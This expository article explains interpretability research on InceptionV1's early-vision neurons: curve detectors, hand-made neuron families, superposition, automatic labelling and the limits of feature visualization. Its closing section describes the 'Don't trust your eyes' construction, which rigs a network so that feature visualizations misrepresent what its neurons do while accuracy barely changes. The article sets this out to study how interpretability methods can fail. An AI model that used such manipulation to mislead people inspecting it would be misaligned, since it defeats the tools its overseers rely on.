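# Curve detectors and other early-vision neuron families in InceptionV1

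## InceptionV1's first layers and the claim that a neuron has one meaning

InceptionV1 is a convolutional neural network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. A team from Google and two American universities entered it, under the name GoogLeNet, in the 2014 ImageNet image-recognition challenge and won the classification task. Some years later, a group at OpenAI examined the network neuron by neuron and argued, in a series of articles in the online journal Distill, that many of its neurons each detect one thing that a person can describe. They studied most thoroughly a set of ten neurons in the fifth layer that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. If they are right, a person could in principle read at least part of a neural network the way an engineer reads a circuit diagram, but such a reading would be wrong from the start if the neurons only appear to have one meaning.

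### How the early layers work

An image enters InceptionV1 as a grid of 224 × 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value. A convolutional layer turns one stack of grids into another. Each neuron in the layer has a set of weights, positive and negative numbers that cover a small square window of the stack below. At every position the network multiplies the values inside the window by the weights, sums the products and adds a constant *b*, the bias. The result is the neuron's pre-activation:

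z(x, y) = b + Σ w(c, i, j) · a(c, x + i, y + j)

Here a(c, x + i, y + j) is the value of input grid c at a small offset (i, j) from the current position, and the sum runs over all grids and offsets in the window. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, then replaces negative values with zero, so the neuron's activation is max(0, z). A neuron with only two weights, −1 on the left pixel and +1 on the right, is a crude edge detector. Its activation is zero on a uniform surface and positive where the image steps from dark to light, going from left to right. Where the image steps from light to dark, the sum is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero, so the neuron detects edges of only one polarity.

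Neurons deeper in the network often have negative pre-activations. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) reports that one curve neuron's pre-activation averages about −200 across the ImageNet photographs, and that the neuron is active in 11% of cases.

A neuron applies the same weights at every position, so its output is a map of values. The Circuits articles in Distill call the whole map one neuron or "unit", while other authors call it a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it. By the Circuits definition, the layer mixed3b has 480 neurons, although it produces 28 × 28 × 480 = 376,320 numbers for each image. The label 3b:379 means neuron 379 of that layer.

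A neuron's receptive field is the patch of the original image that can influence one of its values. Receptive fields grow from layer to layer because each window covers values that already summarize windows in earlier layers. The neuron counts, filters and grids in the table below come from *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014), and the last column is calculated from the paper's filter sizes and strides.

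| Layer | Neurons | Filter sizes | Grid of positions | Receptive field, pixels across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 | 112 × 112 | 7 |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 | 56 × 56 | 11 |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 | 56 × 56 | 19 |
| mixed3a | 256 | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5, pooling | 28 × 28 | up to 59 |
| mixed3b | 480 | 1×1, 3×3, 5×5, pooling | 28 × 28 | up to 91 |

The counts sum to 1,056. Max pooling between some layers keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halves the grid's resolution.

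Each of the two "mixed" layers has four branches that run in parallel on the same input: one with 1×1 filters, one with 3×3, one with 5×5, and one that pools and then applies 1×1 filters. The layer's output is the four results stacked together. Large filters over many input maps take a lot of computation, so the 3×3 and 5×5 branches begin with a bottleneck. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch compresses the 256 maps of mixed3a into 32 with 1×1 filters and a ReLU, then computes its 96 neurons from those 32. The neurons in this branch therefore have no direct weights to neurons in mixed3a. In *Zoom In*, the opening essay of the Circuits series, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) multiply the two sets of weights together to connect the two layers, and they acknowledge that the product ignores the ReLU in between.

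Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, count 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b, including detectors for curves, circles, spirals and S-shapes. All 30 are in the small 5×5 branch, which has 96 neurons. They put the probability of this happening by chance below 1 in 10²⁰. The wider filter may be part of the reason, but the 5×5 branch of mixed3a has no curve neurons and contains mostly color detectors.

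Szegedy and colleagues trained the network on about 1.2 million photographs, each with a single category label. Training adjusted all the weights together in small steps that reduced the classification error. A single network, using one crop per image, missed the correct label in its top five predictions for 10.07% of the validation images. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops per image and reduced this to 6.67%. None of the labels were for edges or curves, so any curve detectors in mixed3b formed because they helped later layers distinguish categories such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog.

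### Features, and neurons that mix them

Olah and colleagues define a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning a number the network computes from the image. They propose that features correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in one layer. A single neuron is the simplest such combination. They call a feature meaningful if it genuinely responds, even if noisily, to a property that someone can put into words, such as the presence of a curve or a floppy ear.

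A neuron that responds to only one such property is monosemantic (Olah and colleagues call it "pure"), and one that responds to several unrelated properties is polysemantic. InceptionV1 has some clearly polysemantic neurons. One of them, 4e:55, is in a much later layer and responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualization shows whiskers, fur and shiny bodywork rather than something subtle that cats and cars share. Another neuron responds to dog heads whichever way they face, but Olah and colleagues class it as multifaceted rather than polysemantic because the cases all belong to one idea. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) makes the same distinction. There is no formula for deciding whether properties are related, so a person has to judge.

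Why would training produce a neuron like 4e:55? The usual answer is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature an overlapping combination of them. An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B. A dog in the image produces the activations (3, 1) and a car produces (1, 3), so both neurons respond to both things. The next layer can still separate them, because 3A − B equals 8 for the dog and 0 for the car. Now add a bird, at (3, 3). There are three features and only two neurons, and yet three neurons in the next layer, each with a suitable bias and a ReLU, can tell them apart:

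| In the image | A | B | Dog neuron: 3A − B − 7 | Car neuron: 3B − A − 7 | Bird neuron: A + B − 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bird | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Dog and car | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

(The last three columns show values after the ReLU.) The scheme works as long as one thing appears at a time. When a dog and a car appear together, their activations add up, and the bird neuron fires even though there is no bird. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, meaning that few of them are present in any one image. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a recent text on deep learning theory, concludes that rare features are the natural candidates for superposition, while frequent ones may need cleaner directions.

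Olah and colleagues found what looks like this process in InceptionV1. A neuron in layer mixed4c detects cars, with windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no dedicated car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network already had a clean car detector, difficulty separating cars from dogs is unlikely to explain the mixing.

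Superposition and polysemanticity are different. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that random initialization alone can make neurons polysemantic even when a network has more neurons than features. A polysemantic neuron is therefore weak evidence that a layer has more features than neurons.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) notes that real networks often have single-meaning and polysemantic neurons in the same layer, and that the polysemantic ones become more common with depth in InceptionV1. Single-meaning neurons should therefore be easier to find in its first five layers than in later ones. Success there would not necessarily carry over to the later layers or to language models, where the paper describes neurons in the first layers as often extremely polysemantic.

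### Two ways to look at a neuron

Most claims about what a neuron detects start from two kinds of image. A dataset example is a natural image, or a crop of one, together with the neuron's response to it. A feature visualization is an image made by a computer, which starts from random noise, calculates how each pixel's value affects the neuron's activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Without further constraints, this mostly produces high-frequency static that activates the neuron but shows nothing recognizable. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) reviews the remedies, which include penalizing fine noise and slightly shifting, rotating and rescaling the image at random between steps.

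Natural images show how the neuron behaves across the full range from strong to weak responses, but when things often appear together in photographs, the examples may not show which of them activates the neuron. Optimization can separate what activates the neuron from what merely appears alongside it, because everything in the finished image is there to raise the activation. But it normally shows only one extreme stimulus and may miss other kinds. The 2017 article therefore adds a diversity term, which rewards a batch of visualizations for differing from one another. For 4e:55, this produced cats, foxes and cars. The article suggests that neurons may not be the right units for understanding a network, although it reports from experience that single neurons were interpretable more often than random directions.

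### The Circuits articles and the dispute they entered

Chris Olah, the first author of *Zoom In*, began in 2018 to explain neurons by the weights that feed into them. In the middle of that year he noticed that the curve neurons form a family, a group whose members detect variants of one pattern. He presented the general ideas in a 2019 keynote, and *Zoom In* appeared in Distill on March 10, 2020. It opened what the journal called a thread, a collection of short articles and invited criticism with an open discussion channel. The thread went on to include *Curve Detectors* and an overview that sorts all 1,056 early neurons into families, from edges to fur. *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, on a less expected family, came out in January 2021. Cammarata and colleagues had expected the curve family to take a week, but it took months, and the one paper they had planned became three.

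When Olah and colleagues wrote *Zoom In*, researchers disagreed about whether networks contained meaningful features to study. Many took it for granted that networks build up a hierarchy of such features, and papers had reported neurons for objects in scenes and for the sentiment of a text. *Zoom In* also cites a growing sceptical literature. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that networks trained on ImageNet lean towards texture, and Brendel and Bethge found in 2019 that a model restricted to small local patches does surprisingly well on the same task. Others argued that networks depend on patterns people cannot perceive, or that the neurons easiest to interpret matter less than the rest. Donnelly and Roegiest questioned the sentiment neuron. *Zoom In* adds that people often could not state their position exactly because they lacked the words to distinguish an object detector from a texture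 detector that correlates with an object.

Nearly everyone accepts that first layers contain edge detectors, but many doubt that there are neurons for ears or faces. Curves suited this dispute because they are only slightly more complex than edges, yet people already disagree about whether neurons detect them. Curves are also easy to draw, so researchers can run controlled experiments, and the curve detectors in mixed3b are close enough to the input that every connection can be traced back to the pixels.

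### Four claims about a curve neuron

Cammarata and colleagues suspect that part of the disagreement arises because people mean different things when they say a neuron detects curves. They think it is easy to establish that the image reliably contains a curve when one of these neurons fires strongly. They distinguish four further claims, which they call causality, generality, purity and family.

Causality means that the neuron responds to the curve itself and not to something that often appears with it. Many of the photographs that excite 3b:379 most are of clocks, so a person who saw only those could mistake it for a clock detector. The causal claim would be false if the neuron kept firing after an experimenter removed only the clock's curved rim, or if it did not respond to a curve on an empty background. The evidence offered for the claim is feature visualization and tracing which inputs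 drove the response to a given image.

Generality means that the neuron responds to curves over a wide range of radii, largely regardless of color, brightness and texture. A single exception would barely weaken this claim, but a whole class of exceptions would refute it, for example if the neuron responded at its preferred orientation to dark curves on a light background but never to light curves on a dark one. Natural photographs are a poor test because they aren't labeled by curve radius or orientation, so the experiments mainly use curves drawn by the researchers.

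The family claim is that the curve neurons together cover every orientation. A range of angles at which none of them responds would be evidence against it.

Purity is the claim that the neurons are monosemantic, with no meaningful secondary function. If 4e:55 responded to the faces of cats of every breed, and to the face itself rather than the sofa behind it, it would pass the tests of causality and generality for cat faces but fail purity, because it also fires for cars. A neuron could also be pure without being general, for example if it fired only for thin red curves of one radius. Purity is the most important of these claims for the larger project of reading a network from its weights. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately.

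The claim that a curve neuron has one meaning is also the hardest of the four to establish, because it covers all the images that do not contain a curve. A single class of images unrelated to curves would refute it if they excited the neuron about as strongly as curves do, or often enough to matter to later layers. A search can limit how common such a class might be, but cannot rule it out. Cammarata and colleagues therefore say that any secondary function would need to be rare.

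Weak responses make it harder to judge whether a curve neuron has one meaning. Straight edges and angles excite these neurons slightly, which the authors consider a by-product of how the network computes curves, since a straight edge is a curve of infinite radius. The neurons also respond a little to short lines perpendicular to the curve. The authors list possible explanations without settling on one, including that this response could let later layers use curve detectors to detect fur. If that were right, the claim that each neuron has one meaning would need at least a qualification, since fur is not a kind of curve.

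A neuron that responds to only one feature may not be the only place where the network represents that feature. A neuron in mixed3b could respond only to curves at one orientation, while other curves, or finer distinctions between them, are represented only by combinations of neurons. Gorton (2024) examined this possibility in the same five layers using sparse autoencoders, which are models that rewrite a layer's activations as sums of learned directions.

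## The hand-made catalogue of early neuron families

Chris Olah wanted to spend at least a little time on every neuron in InceptionV1, which has around 10,000 neurons according to the introduction to the Circuits thread in Distill. In 2020, he and five co-authors published a catalogue of the first five layers that places each neuron in a family or a leftover group. The team also put the full list online, with one file per layer.

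The team had no formula for assigning neurons to families. They judged each neuron by its feature visualization, its dataset examples, the weights that build it from the previous layer, and how the next layer uses it. They spent months on some neurons and a few minutes on others. *Curve Detectors* examines ten neurons in mixed3b, and *High-Low Frequency Detectors* examines fifteen in mixed3a. These 25 neurons make up about 2% of the catalogue. For most of the rest, the family label is based on an experienced person's impression.

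Olah's team called the families ad hoc. They suspected that some were real, but described many others as categories of convenience or groupings they had little confidence in. They wanted shared names and a way to divide a large problem into smaller ones. Their model was Mendeleev, who by one account (which some historians doubt) arranged the chemical elements on cards before any theory explained the pattern. They also noted that biologists classified species long before genetics. These precedents are a good reason to sort things without a theory, but people mostly remember the classifications that later turned out to be right. The team left open whether their own families are real clusters or just a convenient scheme for people.

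*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes families whose members are transformed copies of one another, responding to the same pattern rotated, enlarged or shown in another hue. These families can be tested, because if two neurons are rotated copies, an image that excites one should excite the other after a suitable rotation. Depending on the pattern's symmetry, the copies repeat after a full turn for a curve, half a turn for a line and a quarter turn for a crosshatched texture. There is no comparable test for a family such as "textures", so it is harder to say what would count as a mistake in it.

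### Edges and colors in conv2d0

The neurons of conv2d0 apply their weights directly to the red, green and blue pixel values, so displaying a neuron's weights as a small picture shows what it detects. Most of these pictures show either stripes or two patches of color.

The striped ones are Gabor filters. In the standard formula, the weight at position (x, y) is

g(x, y) = exp(−(x′² + γ²y′²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πx′/λ + φ)

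where x′ and y′ are the coordinates after a rotation by the angle θ. The exponential confines the filter to a small patch whose size depends on σ and whose elongation depends on γ. The cosine draws stripes of width λ/2 across it. The phase φ slides the stripes sideways under the patch. At φ = 0 there is a bright stripe in the middle with a dark one on each side, which suits a thin bright line. At φ = 90° one side is bright and the other dark, which suits an edge. Adding 180° to the phase reverses the sign of every weight, and the filter then responds to the same edge with dark and light exchanged. Olah's team found that Gabor filters in InceptionV1 and other vision models almost always come in such pairs, where one filter is roughly the negative of the other.

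A color-contrast detector responds to one hue on one side and a roughly opposite hue on the other, for example orange on the left and blue on the right. These detectors vary in hue and orientation. Rotating the orange-blue detector by 180° has the same result as replacing each hue with its opposite, since both put blue on the left and orange on the right. Four hues and four orientations, each evenly spaced around a full circle, therefore give 16 combinations but only eight different detectors.

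*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) cites the catalogue's count of 28 Gabor filters in conv2d0. According to *Distill: Early Vision in CNNs*, a summary of the catalogue in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, the Gabor and color-contrast families together make up 85% of the layer. These figures imply 26 or 27 color-contrast detectors and nine or ten neurons without a family.

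*Convergent Learning* (2015) had already described both families, edge filters and blobs of color, as what the first layer of a network trained on natural images tends to learn. Olah's team was surprised by how untidy the filters in InceptionV1's first layer were. Other networks have cleaner ones, and so does a later version of InceptionV1 from TF-Slim, a software library. The team suspected that the training signal had reached the early layers poorly. The original network predates two techniques that make deep networks easier to train: batch normalization, which keeps each neuron's values in a standard range during training, and the optimizer Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The TF-Slim version includes batch normalization, which fits this explanation, although the team wrote that they had no way of knowing whether it was correct.

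Some filters are untidy, so deciding which ones belong to the Gabor family is partly a matter of judgment. Instead of sorting by eye, *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs* (2021) fits the Gabor formula numerically to every first-layer filter of a different network. Some of those filters resembled neither a Gabor function nor a simple blob, so the rest of the analysis used only the 48 that correlated best with their fitted functions. Anyone can recompute each filter's score, but a person still has to choose how many filters to keep.

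The weights give some support to the broad division between edges and colors. *Branch Specialization* analyzes how strongly each neuron in the first layer of the TF-Slim version connects to each neuron in the second. The largest pattern in those connections separates color neurons from black-and-white ones, and the next largest appears to separate coarse patterns from fine ones. The same was true of a copy of the network trained on photographs of places.

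### Complex Gabors and the rest of conv2d1

A single Gabor filter responds to an edge only if the correct side is bright and the edge is in about the right place. In conv2d1, Olah's team found neurons that also prefer one orientation but still respond when the bright and dark sides swap or the edge shifts. They named these neurons complex Gabors after the complex cells of animal vision, which the Bernstein Network describes as responding to an edge of the preferred orientation regardless of its exact position.

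Adding a filter to its negative without a ReLU would achieve nothing, because z + (−z) is always zero. With a ReLU on each, the sum is the size of z without its sign:

max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|

An invented filter F covers four pixels in a row, with weights (−1, −1, +1, +1). A step from dark to light in the middle gives F a value of 2. A step from light to dark gives it −2, which the ReLU sets to zero, but the negative filter −F then has the value 2. The sum of the two rectified filters is 2 in both cases, but it drops to 1 if the edge moves by one pixel. A second filter G, with the same orientation but a different phase and weights (−1, +1, +1, −1), makes up the difference. In the table below, 0 is a dark pixel and 1 a bright one.

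| Pixels | F after ReLU | −F after ReLU | Sum for F and −F | Sum for G and −G | Sum of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 0 0 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 2 for an edge of either polarity at any of the three positions, and zero for a uniform row. Stacking several copies of the row makes a square patch. A horizontal edge leaves every row of the patch uniform, so the total stays at zero and the neuron remains selective for vertical edges.

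The real neurons only approximate this recipe, since their 7×7 input filters are untidy and the pairs are not exact negatives. The max pooling between conv2d0 and conv2d1 also makes them somewhat less sensitive to position, because it discards small differences in where a value occurred. Because conv2d1 has 1×1 filters, each of its neurons has one weight for each neuron of conv2d0, so a reader can check the recipe by looking for positive weights to both members of a pair.

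Dey and colleagues list the other families of conv2d1 as low-frequency neurons, Gabor-like neurons, color contrast, multicolor, single colors and hatch textures, plus an uncategorized group. Olah's team noted that some of the Gabor-like neurons are less selective for a single orientation than the filters of conv2d0, and that the color-contrast neurons are more tolerant than those in conv2d0.

Dey and colleagues also tried to recover the main properties of these two layers automatically. They passed a million photographs through the network and recorded one layer's activations at one random position in each photograph. They then applied independent component analysis, which searches for directions in the data that vary independently of one another, and produced a row of synthetic images along each direction. They tested the method on an artificial bank of 28 Gabor filters with known stripe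 frequency, angle and phase, and it found all three properties. Principal component analysis, which requires perpendicular directions, missed the stripe angle. On conv2d0 and conv2d1, independent component analysis with 16 components found the same three properties and four color oppositions, such as green against purple.

This result agrees with the catalogue but does not confirm it independently. Dey and colleagues took the seven properties they were looking for from the catalogue, then judged by eye whether a row of images showed one of them. They warned that a person notices an expected change more easily than an unexpected one. They had no expectations for the uncategorized neurons, so those remained uncategorized. They stopped at conv2d1 because the later layers have many more neurons and no clear list of properties to look for.

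### Lines, corners and textures in conv2d2

The 3×3 filters of conv2d2 can combine neighboring edges from conv2d1, and this is the first layer to detect anything like a shape. About a quarter of its 192 neurons detect lines. A line detector responds more strongly to one longer line than to the several parallel stripes that activate a Gabor filter. Other neurons detect very small curves, corners, or lines that spread apart from a point, and one detects a tiny circle. In feature visualizations, the small curves appear as short straight Gabor segments, each at a slightly different angle from the last.

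All these neurons also respond moderately to an incomplete version of their pattern. A line detector, for instance, fires somewhat for a small curve that runs along the line. The names in the catalogue therefore describe what excites a neuron most, and a corner detector may still respond to half a corner.

Many of the layer's remaining neurons respond to textures or colors. The textures include hatch patterns, Gabor-like textures, and coarse and fine textures. A handful of neurons respond to one texture on one side of the receptive field and a different one on the other. Color center-surround neurons respond to one hue in the middle and the opposing hue around it. Rotating the image doesn't change this pattern, so these neurons differ in hue but not in orientation.

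Shape and texture neurons may not be separate kinds. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (2018) describes two neurons in an early layer of another image classifier, VGG-19. One detects a texture: it responds to a dark grid on a brighter background, regardless of the grid's position or orientation. The other responds to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field, in various sizes and colors, but the shape's position matters. These two neurons are the extremes of a spectrum, with other neurons in between. If InceptionV1 has a similar spectrum, two people assigning each neuron to a single family could reasonably draw the line between shape and texture in different places.

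### Black and white, circles and triangles in mixed3a

Olah's team found that neurons become much more varied in mixed3a. Curve detectors, high-low frequency detectors, and neurons that respond to the absence of color all appear in this layer. Earlier color neurons compare one hue with another, such as blue with yellow, but from mixed3a onward many compare color with gray.

A black-and-white detector has almost no large positive weights. Its large weights are nearly all negative, and they come from neurons that detect various colors. The team summarized it as a logical formula: NOT (color 1 OR color 2 OR ...). As a simplified example, suppose the neuron has a bias of 1 and a weight of −1 from each of three color neurons:

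activation = max(0, 1 − c₁ − c₂ − c₃)

In a gray region, all three inputs are 0 and the neuron's activation is 1. A value of 1 from any one color neuron reduces the activation to 0. The team suggested that such a neuron could be useful because a photograph's lack of color may help indicate its category. A later neuron responds to black-and-white portraits.

*Branch Specialization* counts nine neurons in mixed3a that compare black and white with color. All nine are in the layer's 5×5 branch, which has only 32 of the 256 neurons, and Voss and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance below 1 in 10⁸. The researchers who grouped these neurons by what they detect had therefore also grouped them by their place in the architecture. However, they also used incoming weights to sort the neurons, and those weights differ between branches, so the agreement is less independent than the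 probability suggests. The result would still be strange if the family were arbitrary.

Mixed3a also contains detectors for small circles and eyes, built from the early curve detectors and the circle detector of conv2d2. Later layers contain detectors for larger circles, so this family spans several layers rather than one.

The name "triangle detector" may be misleading. These neurons are built from line detectors and respond to triangles, but the team observed that later layers often seem to use them simply to detect several edges at once, or together with many other neurons to find the outline of a convex object. The name describes the feature visualization well, but probably not what the neurons contribute to the network.

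### Boundaries, fur and half-formed objects in mixed3b

The last layer in the catalogue has 480 neurons of widely varying complexity. Some still detect color center-surround patterns or gradual changes in brightness, while others are crude detectors for very small heads, which hardly seem like early vision.

Boundary detectors are among the most notable new families. In feature visualizations they can look like ordinary edge or curve detectors, but they combine several signs that one object ends and another begins. These include a change of color and a change from fine texture to smooth, which the high-low frequency detectors of mixed3a supply. A boundary detector responds much the same whichever side has the fine texture. For example, it might respond to the outline of a dog against a blurred lawn even where the dog and the grass are equally bright.

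Another large group builds on curves. Besides the curve, circle, spiral and S-shape detectors, it includes detectors for divots, which are sharp curves that stick out, and for evolutes. An evolute detector responds to curves that face away from the middle of its receptive field, whereas a circle detector responds to curves that close around the middle. Oriented fur detectors respond to fur that parts at a particular orientation, like hair on a person's head. They combine simpler fur neurons from mixed3a so that the two directions of hair meet. The team thought the oriented fur family was probably quite specific to ImageNet, which includes many breeds of dog.

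The families here overlap, despite their separate names. The 5×5 branch that holds all 30 curve-related neurons also contains more than its share of boundary, eye and fur detectors, and *Branch Specialization* reports that many of these share components with the curves. An eye contains a small circle, and the outline of an object is often curved. A neuron that responds to the curved edge of a ball could therefore belong to either the curve or the boundary family. Telling which would require testing it on a curved line that isn't a boundary, or on a straight boundary.

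Many mixed3b neurons fit none of these descriptions. The team found them frustrating because they cannot be described simply in terms of edges and colors, yet are not specific to any object. Some appear to be early steps toward detecting a particular animal body part but still respond to many other things.

### Where automatic labels disagree

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) describes a method of labeling neurons that doesn't depend on a small group of researchers looking at pictures, and applies it to several networks, including GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). The method uses Broden, a collection of images in which people have marked where each of many concepts appears, from colors and textures to parts of objects, whole objects and scenes.

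For each neuron and each concept, Network Dissection compares the region where the neuron is strongly active with the region that people marked. The score is the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, a neuron counts as a detector for a concept if its IoU with that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts exceed this threshold, the neuron gets the label of the highest-scoring one. The threshold is low. If the active region and the marked region each cover 100 pixels, an overlap of eight pixels gives an IoU of 8 / 192, or about 0.042, so the neuron passes even though 92% of its active region lies outside the concept.

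Olah's team compared these automatic labels with their own for mixed3b and found many disagreements. Neurons that looked from their dataset examples like ordinary detectors for curves, divots, boundaries or eyes had weak matches to something else, often an object that such an early layer seemed unlikely to detect. The automatic label for 3b:372 was "cat", but the neuron appeared to the team to detect whiskers pointing left.

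Both labels for 3b:372 could be accurate. The neuron may well be more active on cats than on any other concept in Broden, and whiskers may be the reason. The whisker label is more specific. If it is right, the neuron should respond to left-pointing whiskers on a seal and to thin lines that fan out to the left on a blank page, but not to a cat whose whiskers are hidden. The team did not report such a test. Their argument against the object labels is reasonable, but it is based mainly on what a layer this early could plausibly compute, not on measurements of the neuron.

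Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) give a further reason to distrust the object labels. They tested neurons in GoogLeNet and VGG-16 that Network Dissection had labeled as object detectors, and found that the neurons often failed to respond when the object was present and often responded when it was absent. They concluded that such networks do not learn any object detectors in their hidden layers. That conclusion covers much more than early vision, but the same test applies to the hand-made families. Until someone has counted the misses and false alarms of a "fur detector", its name is more plausible than a label from Network Dissection but no better supported.

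### Leftover neurons and depth

It would be convenient if the leftover groups measured how selectivity changes from layer to layer. The sizes of several families do show a clear trend of some kind:

| Layer | Family or group | Neurons | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | Gabor filters | 28 | 44% |
| conv2d0 | Color contrast | 26 or 27 | 41–42% |
| conv2d0 | No family | 9 or 10 | about 15% |
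| conv2d2 | Line detectors | about 48 | about 25% |
| mixed3a | High-low frequency | 15 | 6% |
| mixed3a | Black and white against color | 9 | 4% |
| mixed3b | All curve-related neurons | 30 | 6% |
| mixed3b | Curve detectors alone | 10 | 2% |

Two families account for most of conv2d0, while mixed3b has more than a dozen, according to Dynamically Typed. But the number and size of families depend partly on how finely a person divides the neurons. Someone could group the 30 curve-related neurons into one family or half a dozen without changing how selective the neurons are. A broad family such as "textures" also leaves fewer neurons unclassified than a set of narrow ones would.

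A neuron that belongs to no family does not necessarily have several meanings. The nine or ten uncategorized neurons in conv2d0 each apply a single set of 7×7 weights directly to pixels, so anyone can inspect everything they compute. They lack a family because their weights do not resemble a Gabor filter or a color contrast, perhaps as a result of poor training. In mixed3b, the team described some of the neurons that were hard to categorize as responding to many different stimuli. This fits the view that neurons with several meanings become more common with depth, but it is an impression from looking at images, and the catalogue does not measure how common such neurons are in each layer.

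A sorter can also give a neuron a tidy name but miss a second function that its strongest dataset examples don't reveal, particularly after spending only a few minutes on it.

Counting automatic labels instead of hand-made ones appears to reverse the trend. MIT CSAIL, the laboratory behind Network Dissection, has published results for a network with 96 neurons in the first layer, of which 13 (14%) pass the 0.04 threshold, with labels such as "red", "blue" and "banded". In its results for a third layer with 384 neurons, 110 (29%) pass, with labels such as "perforated", "wheel" and "dog". This increase is weak evidence that neurons become easier to understand further from the pixels, because Broden has many words for objects and materials but no obvious one for an edge at 30°. The hand-made catalogue has the opposite bias, since its vocabulary of edges, colors and simple shapes fits the first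 layers best and starts to become inadequate in mixed3b.

Gorton found that certain early neurons that had seemed uninterpretable combine with others to form features that a person can describe. Some of the neurons that people could not sort into families may do the same.

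## Evidence from optimized images, natural images and hand labels

The Circuits team named most neurons in the catalogue by looking at a handful of pictures for a few minutes, but spent far longer on one of the curve detectors, 3b:379. They studied only this neuron so closely because parts of the work were slow and manual, and they expected the main findings to apply to the other nine curve detectors in mixed3b.

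### What optimization produces

Every image optimized to excite a curve detector contained a curve, even when the optimization included a diversity term. The images also had bright, opposite hues on the two sides of the curve and short lines perpendicular to it.

The version of the term in *Feature Visualization* compares images by which neurons are active together. For each image m, it computes a matrix with one entry for every pair of neurons i and j in a layer:

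Gₘ(i, j) = Σ aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y)

The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix records which patterns occur together but not where in the image they are. The diversity term is the negative sum of the cosine similarities between these matrices, over all pairs of different images m and n:

C = − Σ cos(Gₘ, Gₙ)

The cosine is 1 when two matrices have the same proportions and smaller otherwise. Maximizing C together with the neuron's activation therefore makes the images more different from each other.

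The diversity term can considerably change how a neuron is interpreted. A plain visualization of neuron 143 in the later layer mixed4a shows eyes and downward-curving edges, like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upward, which suggests that the neuron mostly responds to fur. The photographs that excite it fit this interpretation, and they include a spoon with roughly the color and texture of dog fur. The same technique showed that 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars. If the curve detectors had a second stimulus that excited them about as much as curves do, the diversity term would have had a good chance of finding it, and the Circuits team claimed no more than this. A search for the strongest response could easily miss a second kind of stimulus that excites the neuron only weakly.

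The team also took the optimized images as evidence of causality, because optimization starts from noise, which contains no clocks or wheels. If a curve appears without the rest of the clock, the curve itself excites the neuron. This is a good argument that a curve is sufficient, but it doesn't rule out that some quite different image would also excite the neuron.

The constraints on the optimization also affect the result. Penalizing fine noise also discourages fine edges. Stronger constraints make the image more realistic, but leave it unclear how much of the image comes from the network and how much from the constraints. The diversity term can introduce unrelated details, such as stray eyes, because they make the images differ.

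Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, found that optimized images almost always activate InceptionV1 neurons about ten times as strongly as the photographs that activate them most. When the researchers stopped the optimization at the level photographs reach, the images had little color contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

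### When optimized images mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built a version of InceptionV1 in which the visualizations have nothing to do with the network's normal behavior. They started with two neurons in the last layer, F for feathers and D for donuts, and added a small classifier E. Its output is 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image produced by feature visualization. This is an easy distinction, since such images start as noise, and the classifier was correct 99.49% of the time. With a large constant k, a simplified formula for the new neuron A is

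A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E))

For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. Neuron A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, while its visualization shows a donut. By repeating this across the last layer, the researchers shuffled all its visualizations, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

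In a second network, ResNet-50, adding neurons made the visualizations of all 512 neurons in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. This manipulation didn't use a classifier. Instead, the added neurons stay inactive at the activation levels that photographs produce and switch on only at the much higher levels that optimization reaches.

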